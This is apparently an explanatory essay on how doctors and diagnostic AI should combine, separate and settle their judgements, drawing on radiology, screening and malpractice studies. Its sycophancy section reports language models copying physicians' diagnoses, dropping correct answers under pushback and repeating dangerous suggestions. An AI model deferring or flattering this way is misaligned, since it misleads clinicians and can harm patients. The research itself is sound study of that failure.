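Patients may also object to autonomous AI. The radiologist Nina Kottler told Radiology Today that patients "do not desire to have their health care performed autonomously by AI systems", and concluded that hospitals should instead improve collaboration between people and AI.

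If radiologists never learn to combine the evidence, a formula could do it for them as an alternative to separation. A radiologist could read the scan without seeing the prediction, and the formula could then combine her assessment with the prediction, as in the 0.88 benchmark. That would keep her clinical information and avoid both updating errors. Agarwal and colleagues left this option for future work because radiologists who knew a formula would adjust their answers might report them differently.

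## Anchoring: who answers first and who has seen whose answer

A radiologist who reads a scan before she sees the program's prediction can't be drawn towards it while she reads. This pull is called anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), using a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. People watched the wheel spin, said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65.

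In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 anchoring experiment, people saw a number from a wheel of fortune before estimating what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The number was irrelevant to the question, so any influence it had on their estimates was a mistake. A program's diagnosis, however, is usually evidence about the patient, so a doctor who moves towards it may be anchored or may be using good information sensibly.

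### Telling anchoring from sensible use

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Deciding fast and slow* that anchoring helps explain why people working with a machine so often do worse than the machine alone. They suggested that people stop exploring alternatives once they see an answer. They showed online workers a statistical model's predictions of whether students would pass a class, then asked the workers to make their own. They told the workers that the model was 85 percent accurate and chose 15 practice cases that matched this figure. On the 36 test cases, the predictions shown were right only 58 percent of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of them. Workers with 25 seconds per case followed the reversed predictions less often than workers with less time. In another experiment, workers who saw a model's predictions did worse than unaided workers on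 the cases the model got wrong.

Collins (2025) argues in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that none of this reveals a bias. The workers could have avoided the loss only by ignoring the model on the cases where it was wrong, and they had every reason to think it was good. On the cases it got right, they did better than unaided workers. The gains and losses roughly cancelled because the model was about as accurate as the workers. Collins suspects that if the model had really been 85 percent accurate, the researchers would have found people using it too little.

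The objection seems right. Even the effect of extra time is consistent with sensible use of the model, because a worker who studies the data for longer has more evidence of her own to weigh against the model's.

The same doubt applies to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. After a two-week break, they repeated the task with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved their performance overall, but they abandoned a correct estimate after wrong advice at a rate of about 7 percent. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's number had nearly as much influence as the expert's own earlier one, which the researchers describe as a moderate anchoring effect.

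But if the AI was about as accurate as the experts and its errors were independent of theirs, this near-equal weighting was almost ideal. If the AI was more accurate, they gave it too little weight. The AI may also have influenced the experts less than it appears. An expert who looks at an image again after two weeks makes a fresh estimate, which will tend to be close to an accurate AI's number even if she ignores the AI.

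Half of the images came with a time limit, so the experiment also compares hurried experts with unhurried ones. Hurried experts gave the AI more weight, though still slightly less than their own earlier estimate. Under time pressure, wrong advice didn't overturn correct estimates more often, but the resulting errors were larger. Leaning on the AI is reasonable when there is no time to examine the cells properly, but an expert who relies on it will be further off when it is badly wrong.

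A better test for anchoring changes only the order in which doctors see the same information. Suppose researchers randomly divide doctors into two groups and give both the same scans and recommendations. One group sees each recommendation before judging the scan. The other judges the scan first, then sees the recommendation and may revise. For both groups, the final odds of disease should equal the starting odds multiplied by the combined strength of the scan and the recommendation, and that product doesn't depend on which came first.

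If the two groups still give different final answers, the order affected their answers, and sensible use of information can't fully explain the difference. The doctors may have been drawn toward the early answer, or they may have searched less carefully once an answer was on the screen. The researchers would also need to know which group was right more often, since a doctor can be anchored to her own first answer as easily as to the program's.

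### Why answering first cuts both ways

*Who goes first?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with the AI in the end, whether or not the AI was right. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

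Such resistance can lower accuracy. Take the doctor who is right on 80 percent of scans alone. Suppose she ends up siding with the program in 70 percent of their disagreements when she sees its answer first, but in only 50 percent when she answers first, whether or not the program is right. If the program is right on 90 percent of scans and its errors are independent of hers, answering first cuts overreliance from 5.6 scans in every hundred to 4. It also cuts useful corrections from 12.6 to 9, so overall she is right on 2 fewer scans in every hundred.

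| Program alone | Doctor sees the program's answer first | Doctor answers first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 85% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 73% | 75% |

The general rule for yes-or-no questions is

change in accuracy = drop in following × (doctor's accuracy − program's accuracy)

The rule holds however closely her errors and the program's are correlated, as long as she keeps her answer whenever the two agree. Answering first therefore protects her accuracy when the program is worse than she is and lowers it when the program is better. Nothing that Rastogi and colleagues tried made much difference overall because their model was about as accurate as the workers, so the bracketed term was close to zero.

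When a program is more accurate than the doctor using it, answering first helps her only if it makes her reject bad advice much more readily than good advice. Writing down an answer might do this by making her look at the evidence properly. But the twelve radiologists who read knee scans in the studies by Cabitza and colleagues all answered first, and they were hardly more likely to accept the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong.

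The 52 clinical studies that Liu and colleagues pooled in 2025 fit the rule. Clinicians gained more from AI when they saw its output with the case than when they judged the case first, according to the abstract in Fitton's forum post *Nature* (2025). Junior clinicians also gained more than senior ones. We would expect both results if the AI was usually more accurate than the clinicians, especially the junior ones. But the timing result compares different studies, which may also have differed in their tasks and programs. The European guide on thoracic imaging also cites several studies in which clinicians were slightly less accurate when they saw the AI's output with the case.

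The rule also predicts that answering first helps most when a program fails badly. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, who used an AI to help classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI was 96 percent accurate, but its accuracy fell in steps from 90 percent in the first ten recordings to 60, 50 and finally zero. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording, and half gave their own answer before they saw the AI's.

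Average accuracy fell from 81 percent to 58 percent as the AI failed. Answering first made no difference overall, and it seemed to hurt in the last ten recordings, where all of the AI's answers were wrong. In those recordings, participants who had answered first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the others. With 24 people in each group, that difference may be due to chance. The failure to find any benefit is harder to dismiss, because the conditions so strongly favoured one.

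Among participants who answered first, unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, but confidence in their unaided answers fell, and did so sooner than their trust in the AI. Someone who has just written "normal" and then reads "abnormal" from a supposedly excellent program may conclude that she is bad at the task. Answering first would then confront her with more obvious disagreements, without telling her which answer was wrong. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable.

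### When the machine has seen the doctor's answer

An image-reading program gives the same answer whatever the radiologist thinks. A language model can read her opinion along with the case, so who answers first is a separate question from who has seen whose answer.

| | Model has not seen the physician's answer | Model has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician has not seen the model's answer | Independent reading | AI second |
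| Physician has seen it | AI first | Later discussion |

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared consulting an AI before answering with consulting it afterwards in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 physicians in the United States, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each case into a customised version of GPT-4 and could use its analysis from the start. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary references and search engines, then pasted in the case with their answers, which they could then revise. The model was supposed to analyse the case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise both.

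Physicians scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from. The scale covered three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI-first group averaged 85 percent. The AI-second group averaged 75 percent before seeing the model's opinion and 82 percent after.

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most directly affect a patient's care. The two groups did equally well at listing evidence.

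One explanation for the advantage is that physicians followed the model more closely when they saw its answer early, and the model alone was more accurate than they were. Another is that the AI-first group received better advice, because in the AI-second group the model had already read the physician's answers and seems to have copied from them.

Everett and colleagues checked whether the physician's answer influenced the model's in 58 cases, 29 from each group. When the model was shown the physician's three diagnoses, its own list contained all three in 48 percent of cases. When it wasn't, its list fully matched that of a physician from the other group in only one case (3 percent). Recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52 percent of cases when the model was shown the physician's answer and in 24 percent when it wasn't. Instructing the model to work independently evidently didn't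 prevent this influence.

The model was set up to give five diagnoses, so a list that repeats three of the physician's has room for only two new ones. She may also read the repetition as confirmation. The two groups therefore differed in what advice they received as well as when, so the trial can't show how much order alone affects a physician. It had no group in which the physician and the model each answered without seeing the other's work.

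### Tests of sycophancy

Researchers call a language model's drift towards its user's view sycophancy. Everett and colleagues trace it to a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they rate highly. Raters may reward agreement and flattery, so a model can learn to agree when it should object.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the effect in eight models, running several with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of 21 versions. They used 61 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, presenting each one alone, with an expert's list of diagnoses that included the right one, and with a plausible list that left it out. They ran each case 20 times in each condition and always asked for the model's own analysis.

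On average, the expert's list raised the share of runs in which the model named the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, and the misleading list lowered it by 5.4. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 versions and ranged from zero in one version of Gemini 3 Pro to almost 30 points in GPT-4o. The misleading material included some next steps that medical raters thought could lead to a patient's death. GPT-4o repeated 78 percent of these in at least one run, and the most cautious version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11 percent.

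These averages don't show that a clinician should always share her opinion, even though a good list helps about four times as much as a bad one hurts. She learns little from a model that copies the right diagnosis from her list. She most needs help when that diagnosis is missing, and in those cases showing the list makes the model less likely to supply it. With the expert's list, all 21 versions also ranked the right diagnosis first more often. This gain may be more useful, since it could help a clinician who had the diagnosis on her list but hadn't settled on it.

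Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with the models. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis when a model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible alternative when the model had chosen correctly.

| Model | Gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one | Gave up the right diagnosis for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without added reasoning | 86% | 46% |
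| GPT-5 with added reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

GPT-4o changed its answer in response to almost any argument, so its agreement after a discussion was no evidence that the clinician was right. Reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct, rather like the veterinary radiologists who had already committed to an answer. Its agreement would be stronger evidence, but a clinician with good evidence would often fail to change its answer.

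The researchers tested a simple precaution in three models by adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning. It worked fairly well, recovering most or all of the diagnoses lost to the misleading list while keeping the benefit of the expert's list. But it didn't reliably stop the most dangerous suggestions, many of which GPT-5 still repeated.

### Do the errors compound?

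Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, describes a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* which argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. Sycophancy could contribute to this by making the model more likely to be wrong when the clinician is. Without added reasoning, GPT-5 missed the right diagnosis in 24.5 percent of runs when it saw the case alone and in 34.9 percent after it saw a misleading list. So if a clinician has missed the diagnosis, showing the model her list makes it about two fifths more likely that both will miss it.

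That figure is for one of the more easily misled versions, and Lopez and colleagues wrote the misleading lists themselves. Real clinicians make mistakes on cases that are hard for them, where the effect may be larger or smaller. Seven versions lost no significant accuracy, so the claim that errors compound is too strong for them.

Errors can also overlap when the model is never shown the clinician's opinion. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports a study in *NEJM AI* in which language models making clinical recommendations showed the same kinds of bias as doctors, often to a greater degree. If the same detail in a patient's history misleads both the clinician and the model, keeping their answers apart won't prevent the shared error.

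A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* seems to point the other way. Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. When the researchers added diagnoses pooled from several resident physicians, the models named the right diagnosis more often and ranked it first more often. But adding one physician's list to a single model sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it.

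Both findings make sense if a model's answer depends heavily on what it reads. A list pooled from several physicians is more likely to include the right diagnosis than one physician's list, because some may think of a disease that others miss. A doctor asking for a second opinion usually has only her own list. A pooled list could also help her directly, without a model.

### Second opinions between doctors

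Doctors influence one another too. Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues (2012), in *Do first opinions affect second opinions?*, gave 332 orthopaedic surgeons and neurologists in Israel eight imaginary cases and asked how they would treat each patient. Only some were told what another physician had recommended. Surgeons who knew that a colleague had suggested an intervention tended to choose more interventional treatment than those who didn't. The difference among neurologists was small and could have been due to chance.

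Collins's objection also applies here, because a colleague's recommendation is evidence and the surgeons may have been right to use it. But a patient who asks for a second opinion probably wants to know whether another doctor would independently reach the same conclusion. If the surgeon has read the colleague's letter, her agreement is weaker evidence, even if she used the letter sensibly. Breast screening programmes whose two readers work independently avoid this problem, and a clinic can do the same with a doctor and a computer program.

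### Keeping the answers apart

A clinic can keep the physician and the AI from seeing each other's answers until both are on record. Bihorac suggests that a hospital ask for this when a company demonstrates a diagnostic tool, with the physician and the AI given the same case. Current advice to doctors covers only the physician's half. W. Michael Brode, in a review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that Bihorac describes, recommends that clinicians form an assessment before they consult AI, and asks developers to build this step into their software. This protects the clinician's judgement, but the model's answer is still compromised if she then types her assessment into the chat.

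Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's analysis before entering any human reasoning, at least with models that agree too readily. The software can send the case to the model while the doctor is still thinking and show her the analysis only after she has saved her own answer.

The separation should cover conclusions but not observations. A doctor who knows that her patient stopped taking a drug last week should tell the model, because otherwise it will analyse the wrong case. But if she adds "I think this is withdrawal", she makes the model more likely to agree with her. Observations and conclusions are not always easy to separate, since doctors choose which findings to mention partly according to what they suspect.

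A model can also give an independent opinion first, then criticize the doctor's diagnosis when the clinic shows it. The first opinion is still on record, so if the model abandons it as soon as it sees her diagnosis, she can at least see that the answer has changed. A doctor can't really answer twice in this way, because once she has read the model's answer, she can't go back to reading the case without it.

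Having physicians answer before they see the AI's answer can take longer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, cases took an average of 688 seconds with AI second and 631 with AI first, a difference that could have been due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. An extra minute and a half may be acceptable for a puzzling hospital patient. At that rate, a radiologist with a hundred scans to read would need another two and a half hours, though the delay would probably be smaller because her answers would be shorter. She would also lose the speed that makes concurrent reading attractive.

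The arrangement can also reduce accuracy, because it requires the doctor to answer first. Suppose a doctor who is right on 80 percent of scans works with a program that is right on 99 percent. By the earlier arithmetic, if answering first made her follow the program in 50 percent of disagreements instead of 70 percent, the accuracy of her final answers would fall by almost 4 percentage points.

Some hospitals might accept that loss to maintain doctors' skills, but answering alone may not teach doctors much. Bihorac describes a study of fourth-year medical students in China by Fan and colleagues (2026), who gave the students a difficult case a week after taking away their AI tools. Of the students who had practised with an AI that asked them to explain their reasoning and gave no answers, 24.6 percent made the right diagnosis, compared with 14.4 percent of those whose AI had given answers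 on request and 9 percent of those who had practised without AI.

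## Disagreement: how conflicts between human and machine are settled

A clinic that keeps the doctor's and the program's answers separate will soon have disagreements to settle. If the condition is rare, most of them will be false alarms, where one of the two has flagged a healthy person. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 people screened are ill, and that the doctor has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 97 percent, while the program has 90 and 95 percent. Suppose also that their errors are independent among the ill and among the healthy.

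| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Only the human flags | 0.4 | 28.4 |
| Only the machine flags | 0.9 | 48.3 |
| Both clear | 0.1 | 916.9 |

The human clears about 966 people, and the machine flags about 49 of them. On average, only 0.9 of those 49 are ill, or roughly 1 in 55. When the human and the machine both flag someone, the chance of illness is about 71 percent.

A reader who dismisses all 49 flags is right 98 percent of the time. But she missed only one ill person on her own, and the machine had a 90 percent chance of catching that person, so she loses nearly everything the second opinion could have added. If she accepted every flag, her accuracy would fall from 97 percent to 92, because 48 more healthy people would get a false alarm. Accepting them all makes sense only if missing an ill person is at least 54 times as bad as a false alarm.

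Real flags can have an even lower yield. In Aberdeen in 2023, an AI read mammograms in the background while the screening service worked as usual. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI flagged 1,345 women whom routine double reading had cleared. Readers reviewed those mammograms again, recalled 55 women for tests and found 11 cancers, about 1 for every 122 flags. The yield was probably low partly because two people had already read each mammogram. The reviewers chose well in one respect, since a fifth of the women they recalled had cancer. How many cancers they dismissed was still unknown at publication because three-year follow-up wasn't available.

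### When the first reader decides

The simplest rule is to let the person who gave the first answer decide. In the experiments described earlier, people usually kept that answer, and when a condition is rare, false alarms will encourage this habit. A radiologist who checks the machine's flags on people she has cleared will find about 54 false flags for every true one. She may reasonably expect the next flag to be false, but if that makes her stop looking carefully, the flags are useless.

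*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with an AI that flags possible bleeding in the brain. Half trusted the AI when it agreed with their own reading, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. The survey doesn't show how many bleeds the radiologists missed, since they can distrust a flag and still check it.

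Checking can be quick. In Aberdeen, 848 of the 1,345 reviews took 30 seconds or less, and these found 3 of the 11 cancers. Four of the 11 had already gone to routine arbitration, where readers who couldn't see the AI's output had decided against recall.

### Adding a further opinion

A doctor who disagrees with a program might want another opinion, from a colleague or a second program. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested the effect of second opinions on online workers who judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the first experiment, 428 workers read the same 20 reviews alongside an AI's answers, 15 of which were right. Some also saw another worker's answer for every review. These workers followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. The drop was larger for the AI's wrong answers,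 but there were three times as many right ones.

The results were similar when the extra opinion supposedly came from another AI. In a third experiment, workers could ask for an extra opinion. Those who asked overrelied less without underrelying more, but only when the extra opinions usually agreed with the AI. These workers had chosen to ask, so they may have been more careful than the people Lu and colleagues compared them with.

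Some of the extra advice in the first experiment was also poor. One group saw answers that matched the AI's on only 30 percent of reviews. Since the AI was right on 75 percent, those answers can't have been right on more than 55 percent. Half of the workers finished within 176 seconds, although the reviews totaled at least 5,600 words, which would take most people more than 20 minutes to read. Many workers must have relied on the answers on the screen, so the experiment is a weak guide to how a radiologist who has studied the scan would respond to such advice.

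Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 participants across two studies to make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and could revise their predictions. Each AI was right 70 percent of the time. Three AIs improved accuracy more than one did, but five brought no further gain. Participants too readily followed unanimous panels that were wrong. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

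Following a unanimous panel can be reasonable. If three advisers are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they are right 93 percent of the time when all three agree. But the AIs on each task had learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many mistakes, and their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. A hospital that consults several programs trained on the same scans has the same problem.

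### A second person for discordant cases only

A clinic can also take the decision away from the first reader. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes one such procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and breaks the tie.

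The researchers simulated the tree using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfake videos, rearrest and other questions. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with the recorded answers of every possible pair of unaided people. In all ten datasets, the tree was more accurate than people who had seen the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

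Most of the gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong, which made up about 21 in every 100. In another 13, the AI was wrong and the first person was right. The reported rates imply these numbers of correct decisions:

| Who settles the disagreement | AI right (21 cases) | AI wrong (13 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person, after seeing the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
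| Second person, without AI advice | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |

Unlike the first person, the second had no earlier answer to defend. Even so, the second person was right in fewer than half of the cases that the AI got wrong, all of which the first person had got right. Cases that mislead an AI are evidently hard for people too.

In the earlier formula for yes-or-no questions, q is now the second person's accuracy on cases where the first person and the program disagree. Suppose two doctors are each right on 80 percent of scans, the program is right on 90 percent, and all errors are independent. The tree is then right on 92.8 percent, which is better than the program alone. If the program is right on 99 percent, the tree is right on only 95.7 percent, because the second doctor too often sides with the first when the program is right.

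The procedure needs a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. This gives the tree an advantage in the comparison, because people who received AI advice had no colleague to help them. People did worse in the tree than with AI advice when the second person was a weak performer, but with a strong second person, the least accurate first readers gained 17 points over AI advice. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior doctors for this role.

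For the 1,000 people at the screening clinic, the choice of rule affects false alarms far more than the number of ill people found.

| Who settles a disagreement | Ill people found, out of 5 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 4.0 | 30 |
| Machine | 4.5 | 50 |
| Nobody (the clinic recalls anyone whom either flags) | 4.9 | 78 |
| Second human reader | 4.6 | 4 |

The results in the last row look excellent, and the second reader would have to see only 78 people. But these results assume that she is as good as the first reader and that her errors are independent of the others', which is optimistic when a tumour is hard to see.

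### Panels that overrule the machine

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, show how large that problem can be. They used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres and replaced the second human reader with an AI from Google. Pairs of readers then arbitrated the cases and could see the AI's marks on the images.

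The pairs rightly overruled 2,307 of the 3,124 AI recalls of women without cancer. They also overruled 93 recalls of women who had cancer. So 96 percent of their decisions to overrule the AI were right, but routine screening had missed the cancers of 80 of those 93 women, and doctors found those cancers only later, through symptoms or at the next screen.

| Share of interval cancers flagged | Before arbitration | After arbitration |
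|---|---|---|
| Human and AI | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Two humans | 15.4% | 5.9% |

An interval cancer is one that causes symptoms between two screens. The AI more than doubled the share of these cancers that at least one reader flagged, but arbitration removed most of the advantage. Overall, the AI arrangement did about as well as two human readers but produced more disputes. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158.

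Not all 93 dismissals can fairly be called bad judgement. Experts knew where the tumour was in 84 of the women, and in 36 of those the AI had not marked it. The AI was right to recall these women, but a pair of readers who examined its marks would have found nothing there. Three quarters of the 93 also had earlier mammograms, which the AI couldn't use, and a reader who sees no change since the last screen has some reason to dismiss a mark. In 24 women, though, the AI had marked only the cancer.

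Panels may also ask for stronger evidence from an AI than from a colleague. In a Swedish trial of 54,991 women, the panel recalled 4.6 percent of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2 percent of those flagged by a radiologist, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. Yet 13 percent of the recalls started by the AI alone led to a diagnosis of invasive cancer, against about 3 percent of those started by one radiologist, as Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports. Multiplying these figures gives about 6 invasive cancers per 1,000 flags from the AI and 4 per 1,000 from a radiologist. The AI's flags were therefore at least as valuable, though the panel acted on about a third as large a share of them. The panel may have been too strict with the AI, or the AI's good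 flags may have been easier to recognise.

The second readers in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* dismissed 13 correct flags from the AI and, judging by the study's overall counts, none from a colleague. They corrected 19.1 percent of the first reader's mistakes when they knew whether that reader was a person or the AI, and 13.6 percent when they didn't. Hiding the source to keep readers from dismissing the AI's correct flags could therefore lead them to accept more of its incorrect ones.

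Panels dismiss cancers even when both readers are human. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers a programme in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently. Women whose mammograms the panel had discussed and dismissed had higher odds of a later cancer than women whom both radiologists had cleared. A disagreement is still informative after a panel has settled it, so a clinic could record it and invite the woman back early. Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up and extra imaging as possible uses of the AI's output.

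### When the machine's order prevails

A panel cannot help when a decision must be made within seconds. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance system on their aircraft issued an instruction to climb, while the matching system on the cargo plane issued an instruction to descend. The Russian crew obeyed the controller, who repeated his order without knowing about the systems' instructions. The cargo crew followed their system's instruction, so both aircraft descended. They collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

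German investigators concluded in 2004 that the international rules and the operating manuals had been incomplete and partly contradictory about which order took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets these rules, had by then clarified them. Pilots must follow the system's order even when it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is following such an order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

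Speed is one reason for this rule, but coordination is a stronger one. The two systems exchange signals so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. The plan can fail if either crew uses its own judgement, so even a pilot who is usually right should comply. These reasons seldom apply in medicine, where a radiologist can look at a scan again and her patient's safety doesn't depend on another doctor obeying the same program at the same moment. The better argument for letting the machine prevail in medicine is that it is far more accurate, as with the 99 percent program.

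### What a doctor risks by disagreeing

A hospital may give doctors the final word, but doctors must still consider what happens if they overrule the machine and are wrong. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes research by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, who gave mock jurors two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other, a lung cancer. When the AI had found the abnormality, 72.9 percent of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7 percent in the lung cancer case.

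Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that in the brain bleed case, about 56 percent of jurors sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 50 percent did when the AI had also missed the bleed. The second figure fell to about a third when jurors were told how often the AI wrongly clears a scan. Information about the AI's errors also made jurors less likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had disagreed with the AI.

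That information matters because a lawsuit starts from a missed illness. A reader at the screening clinic who dismisses the machine's flags is right in about 54 of 55 cases, but a jury would see only the case the reader got wrong. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may recall everyone the machine flags, which would mean 48 more false alarms for 0.9 more ill people found. The London readers didn't have this worry because their decisions didn't affect any patient's care. They might have dismissed fewer flags in live use.

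Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, separated the AI's advice from the treatment itself. Their participants read about a doctor who gave a cancer patient either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, after an AI had recommended one of the two. The patient always came to harm. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale. These are the averages for 1,202 members of the American public:

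| Treatment given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For the same treatment, the AI's support raised a doctor's rating by about 0.4 points. The doctor who rejected both the AI's advice and standard practice received the lowest rating. German physicians, whose opinions as court-appointed experts often decide such cases, also rated that doctor lowest.

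Reading a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result may protect doctors from liability. In a study of 282 mock jurors described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75 percent thought a radiologist had failed in her duty if she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 percent if she read it both before and after. Jurors seem to reward the extra effort, but making a judgment before seeing the AI's doesn't reliably make doctors more accurate, so the legally safer workflow may not be better for patients. Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association sought more direct protection in November 2026, calling for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

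Disagreement can also reduce a patient's confidence in the doctor. In an experiment that Tutella describes, 135 adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor, and could get a second opinion from an AI assistant. When the assistant disagreed, participants thought the advice was less certain and the doctor lazier. When it agreed, they found the doctor's assessment more credible. Both effects appeared only among participants who thought Dr. Alex seemed human. A chatbot discussing everyday stress is a poor stand-in for a surgeon the patient knows, but the result suggests that some doctors will be tempted not to tell patients about a disagreement. Sundar, one of the researchers, recommends explaining the disagreement, for example by pointing out that the AI was trained mostly on data from patients unlike this one.

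### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and disregard or reverse that output. The article doesn't mention the opposite mistake of rejecting correct output.

The EU AI Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. The rule makes it harder to act on a match than to dismiss one, which suits a setting where a false match can get an innocent person jailed. In cancer screening, the same rule would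 miss tumours that only one reader can see. The second check also adds less protection than it seems to, because the same lookalike can mislead both people.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

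In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. In its guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises makers to explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it was developed on and what is missing from the patient's record. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, however well its maker explains it, so the FDA regulates mammogram-reading programs as devices. The exemption determines what a maker must do before selling its software, but it doesn't settle whose answer should stand when a doctor reviews the basis for a recommendation and still disagrees.

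## Presentation: confidence, explanations, warnings and pauses

The FDA advises software makers to explain their recommendations, on the assumption that a doctor who can see the basis for an answer will judge it better. Designers have also tried showing her the program's confidence level, making her wait for its answer, and warning her that it may be wrong. All of these methods are meant to make her follow good advice more readily than bad advice, but many make her more likely, or less likely, to follow any advice.

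Most of the experiments used online workers doing low-stakes tasks, with simulated AIs or models that are now several years old. The few good studies of professionals mostly agree with the rest.

### Confidence

A program's stated confidence, like a doctor's own, helps the doctor choose between their answers only if it is higher on the cases the program gets right. Suppose the program that is right on 90 percent of scans is 99 percent sure on three quarters of them and 63 percent sure on the rest, and these figures match its accuracy in each group. If the doctor is right on 80 percent of the scans in each group, she can follow the program on the first group and her own judgment on the second. Together they are then right on about 94 percent of scans.

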